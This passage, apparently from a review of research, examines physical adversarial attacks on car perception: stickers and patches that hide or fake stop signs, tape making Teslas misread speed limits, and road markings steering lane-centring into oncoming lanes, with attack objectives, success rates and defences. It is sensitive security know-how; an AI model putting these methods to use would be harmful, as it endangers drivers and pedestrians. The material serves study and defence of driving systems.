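A simulation in *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) avoids the problem of random deletion. The researchers put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in the CARLA driving simulator and had a YOLO detector process the scene as a car approached. The car began to stop after three detections within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for an unaltered sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, it missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed over half, even after the researchers had shifted the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards its surroundings. With the brightness fully matched, it still missed more than 10%.

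This is better evidence that SysAdv can get past a stopping rule, though the rule was simpler than a full tracker. The same simulations suggest that a defence can work. For each image, AdROD generates a new set of slightly different detectors and combines their results. Because the set keeps changing, an attacker cannot tune a pattern to any one detector. Running AdROD continuously eliminated missed stops at every speed tested. A version that uses less computation starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. With this version, the car still missed a stop on rare occasions at 40 km/h, and the extra detectors may never start if the patch hides the sign from the beginning.

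Other simulated cars had either less or more software between the detector and the brakes. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car drove at 85 km/h until its detector reported a stop sign above a set confidence, then braked at a constant rate. It drove past the altered sign without stopping, as one would expect of a car that brakes on detection alone. The test speed was far above the usual speed on roads with stop signs. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition, using patches meant to make the cars stop or swerve. Some patches fooled the neural network but did not move the car off course, because the steering controller or a rule based on GPS overruled the network's output. Attacks that made the car stop carried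 over between programs more easily than attacks on steering.

Appearing attacks can fail in the same way. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) placed a patch on a single simulated pedestrian. The patch caused the driving program to report an average of 18.2 stop signs per run, but the car never stopped for any of them.

The most direct test on real hardware used a small laboratory car. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) report that the car stopped correctly at 30 of 30 stop signs without an attack and at 5 of 30 with one, counting late braking as a failure. Attacks lasting half a second, or seven to eight lost images, caused failure 50% of the time, compared with 90% for one second and 100% for three seconds. This fits the argument that the length of a gap matters more than the overall share of images lost.

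However, the attack worked only when patches covered at least 90% of the sign, and someone who can cover that much of a stop sign has little need for an adversarial pattern. Patches covering 30% or 60% lowered the detector's confidence, but the car always braked in time because the detector still recognized the sign occasionally. A defence that compared the camera's distance estimate with lidar, and corrected it when the two disagreed, raised the number of correct stops to 24 of 30. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks lasting three seconds.

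The March 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also used small cars, but tested lane following at 1 to 2 m/s, with no stop signs. The researchers cite the 2023 result as a reason to test on hardware. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The only physical attack projected false lane lines onto the track. It shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the car's control scale, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the steering target directly. The car converted each image straight into a steering command, with no tracker to smooth out errors, which made the projection attack much easier than one using a sticker on a stop sign.

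Two 2026 tests used full-size vehicles but measured only detection. Wu and colleagues analysed recordings from a vehicle driving at 20 km/h. Two versions of the SysAdv patch fooled an undefended detector in 76% and 72% of images, and their defence cut these rates to between 22% and 35%. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign from 50 m away, and the sign fooled the object detector at 25 m and 20 m. A second network in the same vehicle, trained to outline objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances.

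## Speed-limit tape and sign attacks on production cars

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape made two Tesla models read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, and that cruise control then began to accelerate towards the false limit. Four years later, a larger study tested three published attacks on four newer cars and found that the attacks almost never hid a sign from the cars.

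### From four stickers to one strip of tape

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began by reproducing published attacks, including RP2. The researchers built a sign classifier around a webcam and designed stickers that made it read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. They then switched to speed-limit signs. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, but some displayed the speed limit the camera read and might also pass it to other driving functions.

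The webcam classifier still read a sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or placed stickers on it at random. They needed four carefully placed stickers to cause an error. They then tested signs with stickers on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, which used a camera and an EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, and the attack worked almost immediately. The cars kept misreading the sign as the researchers removed stickers to find the point where the attack would fail. One piece of electrical tape about two inches long was enough. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration.

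The tape is an unusual kind of transfer attack. The researchers developed the original stickers using a substitute model, then simplified them into the tape by testing on the target car and watching its display. In the laboratory, one of their sticker designs made the webcam classifier read 35 as 45, but the cars read the taped sign as 85. The camera probably relied heavily on the shape of one digit, which the tape altered. If so, the test exposed a weakness in one camera and is poor evidence that patterns designed on public models generally work on production cars.

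### What made the car accelerate

Speed Assist, which Tesla introduced in 2014, read the false limit, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control could adopt it as its target speed, but only if the driver tapped the cruise-control lever twice. McAfee found that the attack seemed to work only on the first version of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which engaged every time once the camera had misread the sign.

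Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, describes the demonstration. The car rolls slowly past the sign and shows "85" on the instrument panel. McAfee's driver then switches on cruise control, and the car accelerates hard until the driver brakes for safety at 50 mph, well short of 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, a figure that seems to come from the difference between the real limit and the false one.

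For the same thing to happen on a public road, a driver would have to pass the altered sign, tap the lever twice while the false limit was in force, and overlook or ignore the "85" on the panel. The road ahead would also have to be fairly clear. As Stumpf points out, the cruise control responded to the car in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic. The driver could also brake at any time.

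Still, the demonstration went further than most sign attacks because a physical change to a sign led a production car, rather than a simulated planner or laboratory car, to accelerate past the real limit. The car accelerated after an ordinary driver command, though a driver who had read the sign correctly would have had a strong reason to cancel it.

### How McAfee and the manufacturers judged the risk

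McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Neither company said it planned to fix the existing system. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Tesla said it would not fix hardware problems on that generation of cars. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handled such signs.

Mobileye also argued that the altered sign could fool a human driver. According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, the company added that it had designed the system to assist a driver, and that autonomous vehicles would check the camera's reading against crowd-sourced maps and other data.

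The first argument is only partly convincing. The camera's mistake is easier to excuse if the tape could also fool a person, but McAfee observed that many people noticed nothing wrong, which suggests that they still read 35, although neither company reported a controlled test of how drivers read the sign. A driver can also judge the sign by its surroundings, since an 85 mph limit would look absurd on most streets where 35 is plausible. The 2016 system evidently lacked a check strong enough to reject that reading. A map that recorded the limit could provide one.

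McAfee tried the attack on one 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the camera did not appear to misread the sign. This result supports Mobileye's claim, but McAfee called the testing "very limited", so it does not show how well newer cameras resist other alterations. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and McAfee found that Tesla's newest cars did not appear to read speed-limit signs in early 2020.

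Stumpf estimated that around 50,000 Teslas, built between September 2014 and October 2016, had the vulnerable camera. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and other makers also used the EyeQ3, but apparently no one has tried the tape on their cars. His upper estimate of 5.7 million EyeQ3 vehicles worldwide is doubtful. He subtracted an early total for Mobileye from a 2018 total of 8.7 million chips, but McAfee reported that Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles by early 2020. A car with the same chip also did not necessarily use speed-limit signs to control its speed.

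McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time" but thought an attacker could conceivably cause harm. Steve Povolny, who led its research group, told Claims Journal that attackers were unlikely to use the method until there were "truly autonomous vehicles", and he hoped manufacturers would have dealt with such flaws by then. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, was more worried. She saw a weakness in the technology generally, not just in Tesla's or Mobileye's products, and stressed that an attacker needed access only to the car's surroundings.

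Driverless taxis now carry passengers, which meets part of Povolny's condition. But their cameras, maps and speed-control software differ from those of a 2016 Tesla, so McAfee's result cannot show how these taxis would respond to the tape.

### Three hiding attacks on four newer cars

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four production models from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out whether the attacks worked on cars in general. They discovered sign memory in this study, which was published in 2024 and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They listed only two earlier tests of printed sign attacks on production cars, one on a single Tesla model and the other on a single unidentified model. In both, the testers tried each attack once.

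The researchers tested four cars, which they call C1 to C4, but listed five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They included one of the five as a decoy to protect the manufacturers' identities, as agreed with the companies. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed-limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

The researchers chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world: the detector version of RP2, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and Jia and Lu's method. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt all three attacks with the teams' advice. The rebuilt RP2 attack hid signs from its original target model in 60.5% of images (published rate 63.5%), Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 84.5% (published rate 60.5%), and Jia and Lu's method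 in 98.7% (published rate 98.8%). Failures on the cars are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies.

The researchers designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. Three attack methods and two models give six versions for each sign. The four cars had five sign-reading functions in total, and six versions for each function make 30 combinations.

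The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect even an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. The researchers ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the correct sign did not appear on the driver's display in time. A stop sign had to appear before the car passed it, and a speed limit had to appear as the car passed, which is when all three cars normally displayed one.

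All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop-sign combinations that worked | Speed-limit combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Jia and Lu | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

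Both successes were against C2's stop-sign function. Each method failed every time when the researchers used the other substitute model to design the stickers, and neither hid the speed-limit sign from C2. Jia and Lu's method failed on all four, although it had the best published transfer rate and had reportedly worked on an unidentified production car.

Overall, 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Some of the drop comes from a stricter measure, since the papers mostly reported frame-level success and the car tests measured system-level success. But transfer rates on public models were also a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. They put the three methods in the wrong order, with RP2 lowest even though it worked on C2.

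The 6.67% figure also gives every combination equal weight, regardless of how many of each car are on the road, so it isn't the chance that an attacker would succeed against a randomly chosen car. An attacker with access to the same car model as C2 could try several designs in private and keep one that worked, but none of these designs would have worked against the other three cars.

Wang and colleagues could not say why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggested that its maker may have made the detector more cautious to reduce false alarms, used an older model design because cars take years to develop, or tuned the detector differently for different signs. They reported the problem to the manufacturer.

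### How the researchers found sign memory

Because of the many failures, the researchers examined what the cars did after detecting a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

In C2, C3 and C4, the display changed at the sign's old position in every trial, even after 60 seconds. A speed limit appeared as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed it. C1 never remembered the stop sign, even after 20 seconds. A car that had forgotten the sign should have shown no change at the spot, so C2, C3 and C4 had stored both the sign's type and its location after seeing it for only one second.

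This design is sensible for ordinary driving because a speed limit still applies if a lorry blocks the view of the sign after the camera has detected it. It also makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier.

Sign memory does not fully explain the results, though. C1 had no sign memory, yet all six hiding attacks on it failed. C2 had it and was the only car on which any attack succeeded. The stickers must have kept C2 from storing the sign at any point in an approach that took more than 20 seconds. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered at least as much as memory.

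### The mathematics of a remembered sign

Suppose an approach gives the car $n$ separate chances to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once:

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and appearing succeeds in 96.9%. If both have the same success rate at each chance, hiding is never easier than appearing, because hiding must succeed at every chance and appearing needs to succeed only once.

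On a real approach, $p$ changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into bands and combine their frame-level success rates. Let $d$ be the distance over which the system would normally detect the sign, $k$ the number of equal bands, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances in all and $d/(kvt)$ in each band. If $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the frame-level success rates of a hiding attack and an appearing attack in band $i$, the system-level estimates are

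$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} h_i^{\,d/(kvt)}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}.$$

SysHA is the estimated chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach, and SysAA is the estimated chance that a fake sign gets stored at some point. SysHA multiplies success rates across distance bands, so a low rate in one band can make the whole estimate low. In the researchers' footage of printed signs, RP2 hid a stop sign from its original target model in 56.8% of images on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 m to 10 m away. For a 30 m approach at 30 mph, with half a second needed to store the sign, SysHA is about 2%.

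The researchers did not know how long each car needed to store a sign, so they averaged their estimates over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table compares these estimates with the simple average over images. Transfer results are averages over six public detectors.

| Hiding attack | White-box, images | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, images | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
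| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and Lu | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 does better as a transfer attack than as a white-box attack because its transfer results, averaged over the six detectors, have no band as weak as the 10% band.

The formulas can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhao and colleagues' white-box hiding attack worked in about three times as many images as their appearing attack. With sign memory, the estimated system-level success rates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. For transfer attacks, they are 12.4% and 64.2%. A refinement that raised an appearing attack's frame-level success by 22 percentage points raised its system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version would already have worked on almost every approach.

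By the same reasoning, a defender may need only one correct detection to stop a hiding attack, but has to reject the fake sign every time to stop an appearing attack.

These estimates make the strong assumption that the chances are independent, although real successes and failures tend to come in runs. If all the chances succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing attacks with $p = 0.5$ would each work half the time. With partly linked outcomes, the hiding rate would probably fall between 3.1% and 50%, and the appearing rate between 50% and 96.9%. The estimates also use the share of images in which an attack works as the probability that it works for a whole storage period. Hiding a sign would be harder than SysHA implies if the car stores a sign after one good image, and easier if it needs an unbroken second of detections.

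SysHA also counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign just before reaching it. That standard makes sense for a dashboard display, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so an attack that fails by this standard can still leave the car too little room to stop at the line. Leaving the last 15 m out of the RP2 calculation raises the estimated success rate from 2% to about 73%. The stickers may not account for all of that figure, because in the 2023 simulation study the same type of detector could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m.

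### What the tests leave uncertain

Three runs give little information about any one combination. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Zero successes in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 63%. The overall pattern is better supported, because the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcome, because each approach already gave the detector many chances to respond differently. Many more runs were impractical because testing one car already took over two hours, and with 30 runs per combination the daylight would have changed completely.

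The low speed may matter more. If a car can detect a sign from 40 m away and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so before reaching the sign at 5 mph, but only three at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign throughout 15% of the slow approaches and 73% of the faster ones, so the car-park tests may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal speeds. Motion blur at higher speeds might also spoil the attacker's pattern or help to conceal the sign, and only tests at road speed could show which effect is larger.

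The paper doesn't identify the cars it tested, which limits how far readers can apply the results to particular cars. The researchers say their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes the sales of all five listed brands, and they tested only four. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. Even these lower estimates assume that one model represents every car its brand sells, including cars with different cameras or software.

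The signs were temporary, so no map could have contained them, which makes the test a fairly clean measure of the cameras. On a public road, a car might also get the speed limit from a map. The researchers found evidence of combined camera and map data for only one of the 13 brands that advertised sign recognition, and they did not test that brand. This is weak evidence about what the cars actually do, because manuals may omit technical details.

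The researchers also recorded only the display, not whether a hidden stop sign changed the car's braking. Their tests, at 5 mph in an empty car park, could show little about how a driver would respond. If a car only displays signs and fails to show one, a driver who sees the real sign loses only a reminder.

The study did not cover misreadings like the one McAfee caused. If a car remembers signs, the effect of a misreading depends on which reading it keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work at long range, where the digits are small. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question to later work.

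### Posters that add a sign

A later test supports the prediction that sign memory favours appearing attacks. The test is reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a November 2025 preprint that shares two authors with the car-park study. Its text-to-image attack, DiffSign, produces posters that look like advertisements or street art.

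The researchers designed the posters using a public detector and tried them on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another, used with only one of the cars, imitated a "Children Crossing" sign. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with the posters straight ahead or to one side. Each car drove past ten times in each scenario while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the researchers moved the car away from the site and checked that its memory was clear, so that a sign stored during one run would not affect the next.

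The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs, while the hiding attacks on the four cars tested earlier had a 6.67% success rate. Sign memory probably contributed to this gap, but the DiffSign tests also used newer patterns, different cars and different signs. A fair comparison would use hiding and appearing attacks made by the same method on the same cars.

The DiffSign posters were also unusually effective without the help of sign memory. Stop-sign posters designed on YOLO v5 fooled six other detectors in an average of 64% to 100% of images as the camera approached. Their main weakness was darkness, which reduced average success against YOLO v5 from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. The researchers predict that sign memory would still make the attack succeed on every night-time approach, but they tested the production cars only in daylight.

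People were harder to fool than the detectors. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an unaltered one. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, though this was a higher share than for the older patterns that people did not mistake for signs.

The researchers studied the car's response only in simulation, where the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and never stopped for any of three posters made by earlier methods. It recognised one of these earlier posters only at close range, too late to affect its decision. In separate film of printed posters, a detector recognised that earlier design from about 15 m and DiffSign from 30 m. An appearing attack can therefore make a car stop only if it works from far enough away. Speed limits are probably an easier target, because a car applies them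 after it has passed the sign.

A false 5 km/h limit could cause sharp braking if a car obeyed it automatically, but neither production-car test measured this. Cruise control might ignore such a low limit, prompt the driver to confirm it or slow the car gradually, and each response would create a different risk.

### Teslas on sale now

McAfee's result is a poor guide to current Teslas, which have different cameras and driving software. The 2023 Model 3 on the NDSS list may be the decoy, so the list does not establish that a newer Tesla was tested. If it was one of the four cars tested, its results apply only to the sign display in the software it ran at the time.

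The way a sign affects the car's speed has also changed. In the attack on the 2016 cars, a double tap set the target speed to the limit the camera had read. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) chooses its own speed and may exceed the limit, and in July 2026 Tesla removed a setting that let drivers cap the excess, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. In Belgian tests that month, the system recognised 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

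An altered sign might therefore influence a current Tesla less than the tape influenced the 2016 models, if the software gives more weight to a map or to surrounding traffic. It could also have more influence in some situations, because the system can change speed without waiting for the driver to double-tap. A useful test would place altered and unaltered signs on the same closed road, record the car's speed and its display, and be repeated on roads with and without a mapped speed limit.

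## False lane markings that steer the car

Lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver remains responsible. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how small stickers on the ground led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues reported that a road patch resembling dirt could cause a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking switched on, though nobody drove a full-size car over the patch.

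### How lane lines become a steering angle

The software first crops the camera image to the area where the lane should be. A neural network marks points along the left and right lines, and a curve-fitting step turns each set of points into a smooth curve. If $l(d)$ and $r(d)$ are the sideways positions of the two lines at distance $d$ ahead, the desired path is typically the midpoint:

$$p(d) = \frac{l(d) + r(d)}{2}.$$

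A controller calculates the steering angle that will keep the car on this path, and the steering motor applies it. If a false marking moves the detected left line 1 m to the left, the path moves 0.5 m left and the car starts to follow it.

Lane centring corrects the steering many times a second, so a false line starts to turn the car almost immediately, and the edge of the lane may be less than a metre away. By contrast, a misread stop sign usually has to persist long enough for a tracker to accept it, and a misread speed limit may only change a number on the dashboard.

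One bad image still barely moves the car. The version of openpilot that Sato and colleagues studied can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° before the next camera image arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by about 0.3 mm. An attack therefore has to work on many images in a row, while the car's movement changes the view. Normally that movement helps correct the steering, because when the car drifts left, the middle of the lane appears further to the right and the controller steers back.

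### Stickers at a junction

Keen Lab tested a Model S 75 running Autopilot software from 2018. In one test, the researchers steered the car with a wireless gamepad by breaking into the Autopilot computer and forging its steering messages. This was a software takeover, not an attack on perception. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in updates before the lab reported it. The lane tests didn't require breaking into the target car, but the researchers used their access to see which lines the network detected as they designed the markings.

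The researchers first tried to make Tesla's lane detection miss a real line. Heavy digital changes to the camera image worked, but lighter ones left the detected line almost unchanged. Patches around a real line on the ground also removed it from the car's display, though the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version that worked. They concluded that the lane detection was robust against this kind of attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

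A network that can detect a lane line from a few fragments might also detect one that isn't there. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image made the network detect a lane line with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at a junction, where the painted lines stop. With Autosteer on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane.

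Lane centring is meant for roads with lane lines, and Sato and colleagues object that the lab attacked it at a junction that had none.

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla also praised the researchers' skill but told them their report did not qualify for its bug-bounty programme, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the work fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

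The driver could override the system, as Tesla said, but whether a driver would do so in time depends on how fast the car leaves its lane, and Tesla gave no figure for that.

### Why faint marks were enough

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) investigated the same weakness more systematically in *Too Good to Be Safe*. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same car model and software version. They found where the Autopilot computer stored the camera image and the resulting lane image in memory. They could then add a marking to a camera image, run Tesla's own network on it and read the result. This was a black-box attack because they did not know the network's parameters, but it was much easier than a transfer attack because they could test each design on the real target.

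They scored each marking $x$ by dividing the strength of the false line by the visibility of the marking:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{false line}} G_p}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{marking}} \Delta G}.$$

$G_p$ is the network's confidence that pixel $p$ belongs to a lane line, and $\Delta G$ is the brightness the marking adds to each pixel it covers. A high score means a faint marking produces a strong false line. Search algorithms varied the marking's shape, position and brightness to raise the score. The best designs were much narrower than a painted line and only slightly brighter than the road, yet the network detected a clear line.

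The attack worked in all five scenes tested, though the best score on dirty ground was less than a fifth of the best score on clean ground. Before the researchers added a marking, the network had detected no line on the chosen side in any of these scenes. The tests therefore show that the network detects a line from a very faint marking when it detects no other line on that side, but they do not show whether a faint marking could override a real line. Jing and colleagues suggest that the software reject lines that have an implausible size or bend sharply. Such a filter would have to keep worn paint, which can also look thin and broken.

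On the road, the researchers placed stickers at a crossroads and let the car drive through at just over 40 km/h with Autosteer on. It moved 5.1 m sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. They describe one filmed drive and give no success rate.

They also argue that a driver could not have reacted, because the car took only 0.918 seconds to move the 5.1 m, and drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected. The 0.918 seconds can't be right. Even at a steady sideways acceleration, the car would have needed

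$$a = \frac{2 \times 5.1}{0.918^2} \approx 12 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is more than the acceleration of gravity and more than the tyres of an ordinary car can usually provide. A car at 40 km/h travels 10.2 m in 0.918 seconds, so the researchers probably calculated the time from a distance along the road instead of measuring it. The drive into the oncoming lane is good evidence that the stickers controlled the steering, but it doesn't establish how much time a driver would have had.

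Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the markings could change the car's behaviour. It repeated that drivers must pay full attention and did not mention a fix.

### A patch designed for a moving car

Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot on roads that had lane lines. Their patch had to keep working as it steered the car away from its expected path, so they accounted for that movement when they designed it.

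The researchers started with an ordinary recording of the target road and converted each camera image into an overhead view. Software added the patch to this view, converted it back into a camera image and ran openpilot's lane detection and steering on it. A simple model of the vehicle's motion then predicted where the car would be when the next image arrived. The software shifted and rotated that image to match, then repeated these steps for the rest of the recording. This let the researchers test thousands of versions of the patch without a real car or a detailed simulation of the road.

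The researchers also needed a quantity that they could improve in small steps. The steering angle was unsuitable because parts of the controller have no usable gradient, meaning that a computer can't calculate how a small change in the image would alter the result. They used the slope of the desired path instead. For an attack to the left, the search looks for a patch $P$ that solves

$$\max_{P}\;\sum_{t}\sum_{d} \frac{\partial p_t(d)}{\partial d},$$

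where $p_t(d)$ is the sideways position of the path at distance $d$ in image $t$, with left as positive. A larger total bends the path further to the left. A penalty on added brightness keeps the pattern faint. The researchers also limited the patch to shades of grey darker than the lane lines and left the real lines visible on top of it.

This is a white-box attack, since the search uses openpilot's lane-detection model directly. The researchers tested it on 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads. Each recording was tested with one patch to steer the car left and another to steer it right, making 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the simulated car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. Attacks succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how faint the pattern was, and successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average.

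The patches in this test were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. The next table compares their success rates at different lengths with those of two simpler attacks. One optimised the patch for many views of a single image, without accounting for the car's later movement. The other painted a straight false lane line, and the researchers kept the best result among all the positions they tried.

| Length of altered road | Dirty-road patch | Patch optimised for one image | Painted false line |
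|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Keen Lab's line of stickers was less than 5 m long and worked at a junction. In the false-line results, even a 12 m painted line almost never moved openpilot out of its lane where real lines were present. This makes it seem likely that a Tesla would not have followed the stickers on an ordinary stretch of road, but it doesn't prove it, because Tesla's driving system is different from openpilot.

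Patches designed for one of three older openpilot lane models succeeded at least 90% of the time on that model and 63% of the time on average when transferred to another. All three models came from the same developer, so the patches could succeed much less often on another company's system. Sato and colleagues could not test this because openpilot was the only production system with public code.

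Five standard filters, such as blurring or compressing the image before the network receives it, did not stop the attack. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, it still worked at least 99% of the time.

### How long the driver has

Suppose there is 0.9 m between the car and the lane line, and a false marking causes a steady sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The car starts with no sideways speed, so it reaches the line after

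$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9}{0.5}} \approx 1.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

Sato and colleagues assume that a driver takes 1.75 seconds to notice and recognise a hazard and another 0.75 seconds to act. In those 2.5 seconds, the car in this example moves 1.56 m sideways. It is then 0.66 m past the line and still moving sideways at 1.25 m/s.

The conclusion changes if the driver reacts faster. With the 1.2-second reaction time that Jing and colleagues use, the car has moved only 0.36 m and still has 0.54 m left. If the driver can steer back at 2 m/s², the car stays inside the line as long as the correction starts within 1.7 seconds. Both teams argue that drivers react too slowly, but their reaction times fall on opposite sides of the limit in this example. Sato and colleagues took their longer time from a handbook for commercial drivers, where it applies to braking, and they argue that people using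 automation may be slower. Evidence from real takeovers is a better guide than either assumption.

The patches in their tests left the driver less time to react than this example does. An attack succeeded if the car moved sideways by 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road. This took 0.9 seconds on average, which implies a sideways acceleration above 0.5 m/s². A driver who took 1.2 seconds to react would also have been too late to keep the car in its lane, though perhaps not too late to prevent a crash. The local-road threshold is low because it corresponds to a lane only about 2.7 m wide and only requires the car to touch the line.

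A driver might also take over before reaching the patch. The researchers showed 100 people a series of images of an approaching patch and asked whether they would take control. Fewer than 15% said they would 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as for a clean road patch. But the participants were looking at pictures, and the researchers had excluded anyone who said they would take over on the unaltered road.

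### From the patch to a collision

Sato and colleagues separately tested the steps from a printed patch to a collision. To test the printed patch, they built a one-twelfth scale road and placed openpilot's camera in front of it. The patch was designed to produce a steering angle of 23.4° to the left and produced 24.5°. It also worked under 12 light levels, up to that of an overcast midday. But the camera was stationary and the patch was made of paper, so the test didn't cover motion or a real road surface.

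In a driving simulator, the researchers started openpilot from 18 positions in a highway scene and 18 in a local-road scene, and repeated each run ten times. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The patch in these scenes was 70 m long, about twice the length of the longest one in the tests on recorded roads.

The real-vehicle test used a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed, driving at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten normal runs. The researchers fed false lane-detection results from the simulator directly into openpilot instead of putting a patch on the road, partly because they had no private test track where they could lay one. The test therefore shows what can happen after lane detection fails, but provides no evidence that a patch would make it fail at full scale.

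The test does give useful evidence about the car's other safety functions. Lane-departure warning gave no alert because it relied on the same false lane lines as the steering. Forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated, which Sato and colleagues attribute to a cautious design that brakes only when a collision is very likely. The cardboard boxes may also have contributed, since they reflect radar poorly and don't look like a vehicle. A real truck might have triggered the brakes, but braking alone would not have returned the car to its lane.

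### Later lane systems and end-to-end driving

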